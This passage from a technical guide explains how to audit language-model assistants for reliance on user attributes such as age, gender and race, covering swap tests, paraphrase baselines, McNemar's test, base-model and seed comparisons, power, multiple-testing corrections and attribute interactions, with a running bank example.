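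Some of the 80 flips may come from chance or from the model's sensitivity to any change of wording, which the bank has to measure separately. Every flip still contains one wrong ending, because the right ending depends only on the question's complexity. Sorting the 70 questions by complexity shows which customer got the wrong ending. On a simple question, the older customer makes a needless appointment, and on a complex one, the younger customer misses advice.

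### Free text, tone and refusals

Most chatbots write free-form replies instead of choosing between two endings, so an auditor has to turn the replies into something countable. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) made 6,000 open-ended requests for advice on negotiating a job offer, posing as users who said they were men or women. They extracted the employment terms mentioned in the replies and grouped similar ones. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support, and advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement.

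In the second stage, four models ranked a fixed list of 25 terms for candidates whose gender the prompt signalled by first name and pronoun. Across 80,000 requests, the models gave remote work and parental leave a higher priority for women, and stock options and relocation assistance a higher priority for men. All four models also recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 on Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An audit of salaries alone would have missed the difference in priorities. The fixed list made the replies easy to compare, while the open-ended first stage had found topics that the researchers might not have thought to list. The first-stage prompts deliberately said little about the candidates, which left more room for gender to influence the advice than a detailed request would.

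Auditors can measure tone by counting words from a fixed list, such as "might" and "perhaps" for hedging. Anyone can check such a count, but it includes every "might" regardless of context, whether the word is part of good advice ("this investment might lose money") or sounds discouraging ("you might deserve a raise").

Auditors should count refusals separately. If an assistant refuses older customers more often and the auditor compares only the answers it gives, the results omit the worst difference. The same applies to replies in the wrong format. Weeber and colleagues excluded these replies, which were about 1% of the total. Excluding them does little harm unless they are concentrated in one group.

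For larger differences in content, many auditors use another language model as a judge. In OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, GPT-4o compared replies to users with different names, such as John and Amanda, without seeing the names. Its answers about gender matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time, but agreement was lower on racial and ethnic stereotypes. The judge found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, but some of that difference may come from its lower reliability on race and not from ChatGPT.

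Hiding a user's age from a judge doesn't help if the reply reveals it with a phrase like "at 68, you may prefer". A judge can also share the stereotypes of the model it is checking and so find a biased reply normal. If the auditor asks which of two replies suits an older person better, the judge may pick one even when there is no real difference. Auditors can reduce these problems by removing mentions of the attribute, showing each pair in both orders, allowing "no difference" as an answer, and having people rate a sample of replies for each attribute tested.

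### Choosing the cue

The bank can tell the assistant a customer's age in several ways, some clearer than others. Tonneau and colleagues measured how clearly different cues signal race by asking models whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often the model answered "Black" when the prompt contained a cue that the user was Black.

| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
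|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name, from three lists | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| African American Vernacular English (AAVE) | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

Stating the attribute explicitly gives the cleanest comparison because the statement conveys little else. But people seldom announce their race or gender before asking about a salary, and Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat such an announcement as a request for a tailored answer. Stating an age is more natural in the bank's case, because customers do sometimes write "I am 67".

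A name is more natural but less precise, so an auditor should use several for each group. Weeber and colleagues used five per group, choosing names for which 90% of the people with that name in North Carolina's voter register had the attribute. The choice of list may matter less than expected. Tonneau and colleagues used three lists with few names in common, and the resulting changes in the models' answers had a correlation of about 0.99 between lists.

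Changing the dialect of a request changes its wording. Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5 nano rewrite questions in AAVE and a native speaker review them. The rewriting also lowered the reading level of the text, and a model can respond to that without inferring anything about race. OLMo2-7B never identified the writer of an AAVE prompt as Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of the other two models. Even without an inference about race, people who write in AAVE would get different answers, and a remedy aimed at such inferences would probably not help them.

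Earlier conversations are the most realistic cue, because any message after the first has some history. They are also the hardest to match, because two people's conversations differ in topic, length and mood. In the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, the topic predicted later advice much better than demographics did. Using conversations that began with the same opening prompt, as Tonneau and colleagues did for one of their two datasets, reduces the problem. A stricter method is to take a single conversation and change only the sentence that reveals the user's age.

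For a chatbot with memory, the auditor should store the attribute in the form the product uses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* reports that the memory feature appeared able to increase gender bias in OpenAI's tests. The position of a cue can matter as much as its wording. Weeber and colleagues found stronger effects from cues in the user's message than from cues in the system prompt, while *Position is Power* reported the opposite. Because these findings conflict, the bank should test the cue wherever its own software puts it.

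### Different cues lead to different conclusions

*One Persona, Many Cues* tests whether an auditor would reach the same conclusion with a different cue to the user's identity. Weeber and colleagues used six cues. Four were a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and two were earlier conversations, written by either people or a language model. The study combined these cues with ten user identities, each defined by a single gender, ethnicity or age, and put 1,666 questions from eight tasks to seven models. Pairing each task with each of these three attributes gave 24 combinations.

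Explicit statements in the user's message produced a significant difference between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations, conversations written by people did so in nine, and names in the system prompt did so in only one. For seven of the nine combinations where conversations produced a difference, no other cue led to exactly the same differences. An auditor who used only one type of cue could therefore conclude that models treat groups differently on almost every task or on almost none, depending on the cue.

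The answers under different cues were still highly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96, but much of this correlation comes from differences between the questions. A model recommends a higher salary for a software engineer than for a receptionist under any cue, so the correlation stays high even if one cue favours men and another favours women.

Tonneau and colleagues looked for such reversals directly, using 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law. They compared Black with White users and men with women across nine combinations of task and model, using three models. For each attribute, eight of the nine combinations had at least two cues that led to clearly opposite conclusions about which group did better. The result from a single cue differed from the majority result across cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

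The effect of a user's age may also depend on how the age is conveyed. When Weeber and colleagues stated the user's age explicitly, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users and more often told them to seek medical attention. In *Language Models Change Facts*, which used real conversations as the cue, older users got lower salary figures and less encouragement to see a doctor. The two studies tested different models, so the cue may not be the only reason for the reversal.

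Both research groups recommend using several cues. The bank could test a stated age in the message, the age field that its software adds to the system prompt, and words that older customers actually use, such as "passbook". It should report the results for each cue separately, because averaging them would hide a reversal.

### Two audits of users' identities

*Language Models Change Facts* audits Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B using conversations as the cue. It adds a new user question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The 534 questions cover five applications: medical advice (102), legal information (100), eligibility for government benefits (100), politically charged facts (132) and salaries (100).

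Because different people wrote the conversations, the researchers could not compare matched pairs. They used mixed models, which are regressions that account for related observations, such as several conversations by one person. The models also controlled for conversation type and usually for the user's other attributes, so an estimate for gender held age and ethnicity constant. This removes some alternative explanations, but conversation topics can still differ between groups.

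The audit measures sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a group's answers differ significantly from those of a reference group. Bias is a consistent difference in one direction across all the questions in an application. These scores resemble the flip rate and the directional effect, except that they compare groups of people. Llama 3's medical answers differed between Black and White users on slightly under half of the questions, and sensitivity exceeded 50% for some groups and applications. The largest average salary gap was just over $400.

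These results are compatible because sensitivity counts the questions with a detectable difference, however small. With thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny shift in probability can be statistically significant. Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of the audit on three other models and counted the answers the models actually gave. Even the most distinct groups differed on at most 2.5 questions out of 50. The group differences this audit detected are therefore unlikely to change an individual user's answer, though small shifts can still add up across millions of users.

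The second audit uses matched pairs and states the user's attributes explicitly. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 requests for career advice and gave each to GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B in eight versions, one for every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. A typical version began "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The researchers fixed the format and approximate length of the replies, set the temperature to 0.2 and took one reply to each prompt.

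Neither model refused any requests, so an audit of refusals would have shown no difference between groups of users, but the tone of the responses did vary. GPT-4's average hedging score was 0.73 for younger US-born men and 0.40 for older US-born women. Llama's average sentiment score, which is higher for more positive wording, was 0.55 for older immigrant women and 0.75 for younger immigrant men.

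The hedging difference is smaller than it looks. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues define the score as hedging words per 100 words, but every average they report is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests a count per reply. On that reading, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words in 30 replies to the younger men and 12 in 30 replies to the older women. Some differences of this size could be chance, since each prompt got only one reply and there are 28 pairs of identities to compare on each measure. The researchers call the results exploratory. The comparison also changes age and gender together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

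Neither audit isolates fine-tuning as the cause, because both tested finished models without comparing them with earlier versions. Born and colleagues say their results could come from the original training data, human feedback, system prompts or the way the model samples its replies. A developer who has the base model can run the same swap test on it to see whether fine-tuning changed the result.

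### Changing the internal representation of the user

Changing the words of a request nearly always changes something besides the user attribute. An auditor with access to the model's weights can instead use steering, which changes the model's internal representation of the user while keeping the words the same.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, show how this works. They generated conversations with imaginary users and trained linear probes to recognise a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama2Chat-13B. The weights of a probe define a direction *v* in that activity, for example from low to high status. While the model answers a question, the researchers replace its activity *x* at certain layers with

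*x* + *Nv*,

where *N* sets the strength of the push. When they asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they pushed the representation towards low status, it said that there were no direct flights. The user's words were the same both times.

In a steering experiment on salary advice with Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, pushing the representation towards higher socioeconomic status raised the recommended salaries by 141%. The wording and topic were the same, so they can't explain the increase. This adds causal evidence, which swapping words can't provide, that changing the representation is enough to change the advice.

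Steering a model's representation of a user doesn't show how much that representation affects advice in ordinary use, because the experimenter chooses the steering strength, which may be far greater than anything a user's message would cause. When only the conversation changes, the advice may barely differ even if the model infers a large difference between users. In a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Gemini estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, but recommended nearly the same salary to both, about $147,500 and $145,000.

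Steering can also show whether a cue affects the reply through the model's representation of the user attribute. In *What gives you away*, a user asked Llama-3.2-3B how to stay calm during turbulence. Adding one emoji moved the probe's reading from probably male to probably female, and the reply then emphasised anxiety and reassurance. Steering the representation back towards male while keeping the emoji removed that emphasis. This suggests that the emoji changed the reply through the inferred gender and not simply by making the message more emotional, but it is only one example.

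An auditor can also read a model's representation of the user without changing it. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured three small models' internal representations of a user's expertise. Stating the user's race often shifted the represented expertise but had little effect on the reading level of the answers. Such a shift could be an early warning, because later fine-tuning might cause it to affect the model's answers. But the answers may already have differed in ways that reading level doesn't measure.

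A model may still rely on an attribute even if steering has no effect. For example, an assistant might have learned to respond to words that older customers tend to use, such as "passbook", rather than to its representation of age. Steering that representation would not change its answers, but changing those words in the customer's message would expose the fault.

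## Telling a real effect from noise and from what the base model already did

In the bank's swap test, changing the customer's age changed the assistant's answer on 80 of 400 questions. Age may not explain all 80, because the assistant might change its answer after any small change of wording, or even when it gets the same message twice. The base model might also have already treated older and younger customers differently, in which case the bank's fine-tuning data did not cause the difference.

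### Answers change even when the attribute stays the same

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that a flip rate can be misleading on its own. They tested the effect of the patient's gender, rather than the user's, by swapping every word that revealed it in 919 medical exam questions where it was irrelevant to the diagnosis. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When GPT-5.2 instead reworded one sentence of each question and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. If gender had no more effect than rewording, a gap at least this large would occur 27% of the time (p = 0.27), so it could easily be chance. A model with 70 billion parameters changed its answers less often, on 7.4% of questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. The p-value for that gap was 0.038, which suggests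 that gender had a small effect beyond that of rewording.

An auditor can't change an attribute in a prompt without changing words, which have effects of their own. Every edit is therefore a compound treatment, the term in causal inference for an intervention that combines the intended change with others. Replacing "I am a pensioner" with "I am a student" changes the customer's age, but also their likely income and occupation. Replacing "I am 68" with "I am 31" isolates age better, though the two numbers still have different associations in the training text. The effect of age therefore depends on the words used to convey it, which helps explain why auditors using different cues have reached different conclusions.

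Yang and colleagues respond by comparing each edit with a harmless edit of similar size, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. The sizes need to match because heavier rewording changes more answers. When they raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, Llama-3.1-8B went from changing 6% of its answers about whether a patient could manage at home to changing 14%. They therefore had GPT-5.2 try up to 50 times to write a harmless edit that changed the same share of tokens as the original edit. This worked for 98% of edits to gender, but usually fell short when the original edit had rewritten much of the text. In the bank's test, changing "68" to "31" alters one number, so the paraphrases should alter about one word, such as "lost card" to "missing card". A heavier rewrite would flip more answers and could hide a real effect of age.

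A neutral word can also serve as a placebo, instead of a paraphrase. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the neutral word "standing" at the same point in prompts that describe people. Across five models, "Black" raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.102 and "White" by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The effect of "Black" is therefore unlikely to come from merely inserting a word.

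Repeating the unchanged question is a weaker baseline than paraphrasing it, because repetition measures sampling randomness but not sensitivity to wording. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop, but an auditor who relied on repeated sampling alone would probably have reported too many effects.

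### Measuring changes that do not flip the answer

At temperature 0, a rise in the probability of "see an adviser" from 10% to 40% doesn't flip the answer. An auditor who can read the model's probabilities can measure such a change directly with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2,

JSD = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*),

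where KL(*P*, *M*) is the sum over the possible answers of *P* log₂(*P*/*M*). The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Here *P* is (0.1, 0.9), *Q* is (0.4, 0.6) and *M* is (0.25, 0.75). The two KL terms are 0.105 and 0.078, so the JSD is about 0.09.

Yang and colleagues compute two divergences for each prompt, one for the edit to the attribute and one for its paraphrase, and use a paired t-test to check whether the first is larger on average. Flip rates describe the whole set of prompts, so they need a different test, the bootstrap. The researchers draw a new set of the same size at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and recompute the difference between the two flip rates. They repeat this 1,000 or more times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the attribute edit did not flip more answers than the paraphrase. Each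 draw keeps a prompt's two results together, since a prompt that flips easily under one edit may also flip easily under the other.

The JSD has no direction: a change from 10% to 40% scores the same as one from 40% to 10%. For direction, Yang and colleagues fit the regression

Δ*ᵢ* = *βdᵢ* + *εᵢ*.

In the gender test, Δ*ᵢ* is the difference between the model's scores for the swapped text and for the paraphrase, and *dᵢ* is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. *β* is the average shift associated with the swap, and the error term *εᵢ* covers everything else. If half the swaps go in each direction, any general tendency for edits to push the model towards one answer cancels out.

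### Effects that disappeared and one that did not

Yang and colleagues applied these tests to MedPerturb, a set of 100 medical texts that includes patients' own questions from Reddit. An earlier study had used it to conclude that gender and writing style influenced models' triage decisions more than doctors' decisions. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama models on three yes-or-no triage questions, using five measures and four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. Only five of the 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model. The gender edits had no significant effect in any test.

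With only 100 texts, the tests could easily have missed a small effect of gender. The smaller model also answered "yes" to one of the triage questions for 99 of the 100 original texts, so there was little for the flip rate to detect. In simulations with similarly lopsided answers, two other measures of agreement between paired answers never detected an effect, however large, but the JSD still worked well.

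The same methods did confirm a gender effect in a larger dataset. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. In Qwen3-32B, swapping gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. But in the regression, changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by the probability of "nurse". A drop of 0.5 would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%, but the models were very sure about most biographies, so few answers changed. This is also why the bank's borderline questions matter.

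### Why direction matters

The bank rewords each of its 400 questions slightly, without changing the customer's age, and compares the answers.

| Change to the question | Flips to one ending / the other | Flip rate | Directional effect | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's age | 70 / 10 | 20% | 15 points | 45 |
| Wording only | 28 / 28 | 14% | 0 points | 0 |

If the bank looked only at flip rates, age would seem to matter just a little more than wording. A simple test of 20% against 14%, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.02. The directions of the flips provide much stronger evidence. If age had no effect, each of the 80 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, so the bank would expect a split of about 40 to 40. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With *b* flips one way and *c* the other, the statistic is

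(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (70 − 10)²/80 = 45.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A value of 45 would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain mathematically why flip rates understate an effect. Suppose the model gives an answer with probability *p*₀ to one customer and *p*₁ to the other. Asking the first customer's question twice produces a flip with probability *f*₀ = 2*p*₀(1 − *p*₀), and the same formula gives *f*₁ for the second. If the auditor takes one reply from each version, the probability of a flip is

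½(*f*₀ + *f*₁) + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The flip rate increases only with the square of the attribute's effect. If age raised the probability of "see an adviser" by 15 percentage points on every question, the flip rate would rise by only about 2 points, while the directional effect would be the full 15.

The formula also shows that measuring the baseline for only one of the two customers can mislead. With probabilities of 40% for the older customer and 10% for the younger one, repeating the question flips the answer 48% of the time for the older customer and 18% for the younger. Changing the age flips the answer 42% of the time, which is above the 33% average of the two baselines. An auditor who had measured only the older customer's baseline might conclude that age had no effect, because 42% is below 48%.

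How often answers flip on repetition depends on the model and its settings. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran 16 identical medical cases, the share of paired decisions that differed ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Setting the temperature to 0 removed all the differences in three of the four models they ran locally, but decisions from a model on a commercial service still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. The bank therefore has to measure this rate on its own assistant, with the same settings as in the swap test.

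A lopsided split still doesn't prove that the attribute is responsible, because a harmless edit can also push answers in one direction. Yang and colleagues found this when they repeated an older study of racial bias in pain treatment with GPT-2 Large. Changing the patient's race or gender significantly shifted the probability of refusing treatment in five of 28 comparisons, but paraphrasing did so in 18 of 28. By contrast, *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) found that adding neutral context changed 26 models' individual answers to statistics questions but had no consistent effect on accuracy. The bank therefore has to check the direction of its own paraphrase flips, and their even split of 28 to 28 makes the age result convincing.

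This also weakens one of the null results from Yang and colleagues, who re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people of different ages, races and genders, using 70 scenarios and two Llama models. In the larger model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.0 on average. None of the 14 demographic comparisons showed a significantly larger change than paraphrasing, but these tests compared only the sizes of the changes. A consistent shift could fail such a test if paraphrases caused equally large shifts in both directions, as in the bank's example, so the result doesn't rule out a directional bias.

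Conversely, McNemar's test would miss the problem with assistant C from the first section, because its flips in the two directions cancel out. Comparing its 100% flip rate with the paraphrase baseline would reveal the problem, so the bank needs both tests.

### Comparing with the base model

The bank has shown that its assistant relies on age, but not that fine-tuning caused this. To check, the bank runs the same swap test on the base model, with the same questions and settings. Swapping the age changes 40 answers, 24 towards an adviser for the older customer and 16 the other way. The base model's directional effect is therefore (24 − 16)/400, or 2 percentage points. The fine-tuned model's was 15, so fine-tuning appears to have added 13 points.

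McNemar's statistic for the base model is 1.6, which is not significant. This alone doesn't show that the two models differ, because one of two similar effects can be significant while the other is not. The bank should test the 13-point difference directly. For each model, it scores every question +1 if only the older customer is sent to an adviser, −1 if only the younger one is, and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's on each question and bootstraps the questions to get a confidence interval. If flips in the two models are unrelated, the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 18 points.

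The comparison works only if the base model is the exact model the bank fine-tuned. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), a study of models that match people to jobs, compared fine-tuned versions of a large model with a smaller model that had not been fine-tuned. It acknowledges that the differences between them combine the effects of fine-tuning and model size.

An auditor who doesn't compare the fine-tuned model with its base model could easily blame fine-tuning for a problem the base model already had. Fuentes and Mueller found that most demographic gaps in how much expertise models attribute to users existed before instruction tuning, the general fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Some other gaps grew during instruction tuning, including the gap in reading level between answers to users of different ages.

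In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the influence of the base model from that of the fine-tuning data by swapping datasets between models. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by other developers.

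These results make it more plausible that a bias found after fine-tuning was there beforehand, but they may not apply to the bank's data. The instruction datasets were broad and had no deliberately strong link between an attribute and an answer, whereas in the bank's records age predicts the ending 90% of the time. The study also didn't test user attributes.

### A balanced control and repeated training

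Some of the 13 points may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the correlation. As in the experiments with planted correlations, the bank needs a control model, made by fine-tuning the same base model on data in which age and complexity are unrelated.

Its records contain only 500 conflict cases of each kind, so its largest possible balanced set has 500 records in each of the four cells, or 2,000 in total. For a fair comparison, it should also train a model on 2,000 records that keep the original correlation, with 900 complex and 100 simple questions from older customers, and 100 complex and 900 simple questions from younger ones. The two sets then match in size, number of older customers and number of complex questions. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) used a similar design for image classifiers, training them on mostly younger, mostly older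 or evenly mixed patients and testing all of them on the same balanced images.

A single model of each kind isn't enough, because fine-tuning twice on the same data can produce models that behave differently. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. The error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six runs. The usual 95% confidence interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. On new recordings like those used in training, the six models' error rates varied by 0.04 points, so ordinary quality checks would not have revealed the larger variation among Black speakers.

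The amount of variation depends on what an auditor measures. Ginjala and colleagues measured gaps in accuracy between groups of speakers, not reliance on a user attribute. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned Llama on two datasets with three seeds each and measured how far bias in its internal representations moved from the base model. The average shifts for the two datasets differed by 0.38, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.024.

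Suppose the bank trains five models on each of its 2,000-record sets and measures the directional effect of age in each.

| Training data | Directional effect in five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original correlation | 16, 11, 18, 9, 16 points | 14 points |
| Balanced | 4, 1, 6, 3, 1 points | 3 points |

The correlation accounts for about 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 16 across training runs. Fine-tuning on balanced data gives an average of 3 points, only 1 more than the base model. These figures are for sets of 2,000 records, and the effect of the full 10,000 could be larger or smaller.

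The bank needs these extra runs only to learn whether its data cause the problem. To find out whether the assistant it plans to release relies on age, it has to test that model itself, whether or not its seed was typical.

### How many questions and how many tests

The number of questions limits how small an effect the bank can find. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question answering, gives a formula for paired yes-or-no results that applies here as well. If a share *q* of *n* paired answers flip, the smallest directional effect that a test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time is about

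2.8 × √(*q*/*n*).

With 400 questions and a flip rate of 20%, the smallest effect the bank can reliably detect is 6.3 points. To detect an effect of 2 points at the same flip rate, it would need about 3,900 questions. If only 4% of answers flipped, about 780 would be enough. Reducing random flips, for instance by taking the majority answer from several replies, therefore reduces the number of questions needed. Voting over five replies removed 39% of the disagreement in the main model that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested. However, voting also changes what the bank is testing, because customers receive only one reply.

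Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that McNemar's test typically needed less than half as many questions as a formula for unpaired results.

When a test has only a few questions, asking each one more times does not make up for the small number of questions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes this limit in its own audit, part of which used six medical cases. If race had no effect, the average difference in each case would be equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. All six differences have the same sign in two of those patterns, so the p-value could not fall below 2/64, or 0.031, however many replies the researchers collected for each case. That is too high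 to remain significant after correction for the seven comparisons they made, so they relied mainly on 50 other cases.

The results need correcting for multiple tests because each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the bank runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no attribute has any effect, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the significant results. It finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05*i*/*m*,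 and counts the *i* smallest p-values as significant.

For five tests with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.2, one result is significant at the 0.05 level under the Bonferroni correction, three under Holm and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first search, when the bank will check each finding again, while Holm and Bonferroni suit a final conclusion because they are stricter. The bank should choose the method and list its tests before looking at the results. Testing combinations of attributes multiplies the number of comparisons.

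A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The auditor sets a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and declares the effect equivalent to zero if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. In the audit by Young and Matthews, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different races and sexes remained significant after correction. This was strong evidence against a meaningful effect on pain ratings, because 237 of 238 differences on the 50 cases were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. For opioid decisions, however, the first part of the audit could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* also found no significant effect in any of 36 planned comparisons of job, loan and medical cases.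 For job applicants, it could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one found in an earlier study, but it could not do so for the loan or medical cases.

### Combining human and automatic labels

When a language model judges free-text replies, people can usually check only a small sample of its labels. Prediction-powered inference uses that sample to correct the judge's overall result. The judge labels all *N* replies, people label a random sample of *n*, and the estimate is

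(average of the judge's labels on all *N*) + (average of human label minus judge's label on the *n*).

Suppose the bank wants to know what share of 2,000 replies to older customers sound condescending. The judge flags 30% of them. On a random sample of 100, the judge flags 32 and people flag 26, so the bank subtracts 6 points from the judge's 30% and estimates 24%. If the judge and the people disagree on eight of the 100 replies, the standard error is about 2.8 points, compared with 4.4 for the human labels alone. People would have to label about 250 replies to get the same precision without the judge.

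For a swap test, the bank should make this correction separately for replies to older and younger customers, or apply it to the difference within each pair. Otherwise, a judge that more readily labels replies to older people as condescending would create a false age effect.

*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) applied the method to user attributes. It used answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 186 questions about the 2024 American election. Some prompts began with a statement of the user's race or party, such as "I am a Democrat." There were 72 comparisons, each between two versions of the prompt on one model. For each comparison, people rated how similar in meaning the answers were for 40 of the questions, with five ratings per pair of answers, and GPT-5-mini rated the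 answers to all 186.

Forty labels are too few to learn much about the judge's errors, so the researchers used the other 71 comparisons to learn how its scores relate to human ratings. They adjusted the scores accordingly, then corrected them with the 40 labels from the comparison being tested, so the estimate stays valid even if the judge behaves differently there. This produced narrower confidence intervals than the standard method.

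A common refinement multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor *λ*, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. In a trial that used GPT-5-mini in place of the human raters, so that the right answers were known, estimating *λ* from very few labels made the confidence intervals too narrow. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore fixed *λ* at 1 for the human data.

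Even precise similarity scores need a baseline. Two answers to the same unmodified question may differ in meaning, so an auditor would have to score such pairs too before attributing a difference to the user's race or party.

Human review is usually the main expense, but having people check only the replies that seem hardest to judge may not reduce it. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), sending people the cases on which several judge models disagreed was markedly less efficient than choosing cases at random. A rule that learned where the judges' errors were likely to be largest did better than random choice, but saved only about 10% of the human labels.

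## Testing several attributes at once

The bank's swap test changed only the customer's age. Customers also have a gender, an income and a home town, and the assistant may respond to several of these at once. Testing each attribute separately can then mislead the bank, in ways that depend on how the attributes combine.

### Four ways two attributes can combine

Suppose the bank tests age and location together, using simple questions for which "see an adviser" is the wrong ending. It writes each question in four versions, for a younger or older user in a city or in the countryside. The assistant recommends an adviser to 40% of younger city users, 55% of older city users and 50% of younger rural users. Being older therefore adds 15 points and living in the countryside adds 10. If each attribute has only its separate effect, the rate for older rural users should be

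40 + 15 + 10 = 65%.

The additive prediction is 65%, and the interaction is the difference between the actual rate and this prediction. If the actual rate is 85%, the interaction is 20 points. Comparing the effect of age in the two places gives the same answer, because age then adds 35 points in the countryside and 15 in the city.

| How the attributes combine | Younger city | Older city | Younger rural | Older rural | Interaction |
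|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects add up | 40% | 55% | 50% | 65% | 0 points |
| Attributes interact | 40% | 55% | 50% | 85% | +20 points |
| Location masks age | 40% | 55% | 50% | 50% | −15 points |
| Location stands in for age | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

When location masks age, the assistant responds to age in the city but not in the countryside, so a bank that tested only rural users would find no effect. Masking can also happen without an interaction, if two separate effects cancel. If living in the countryside lowered the rate by 15 points, older rural users would get the same 40% as younger city users, even though both attributes affect the rate.

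In the last row, the assistant ignores age. Suppose 80% of the bank's older customers and 20% of its younger ones live in the countryside. The assistant will then send 48% of older customers and 42% of younger ones to an adviser, and the bank's logs will show an age gap that comes entirely from location. The four-version test avoids this confusion because it includes as many older city users as older rural ones.

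A model can also use one attribute as a proxy for another. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), Ren, Zhang and colleagues had 13 models make choices on behalf of a described user. Changing the user's attitude to risk also changed unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. They then tried to hold the colour preference fixed by stating it, and tested this on five open models. When they stated a definite preference, choices still shifted clearly in at most 3.6% of 477 test scenarios. When they stated that the user had no preference, choices shifted clearly in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model, even though the models could correctly report that the user had none.

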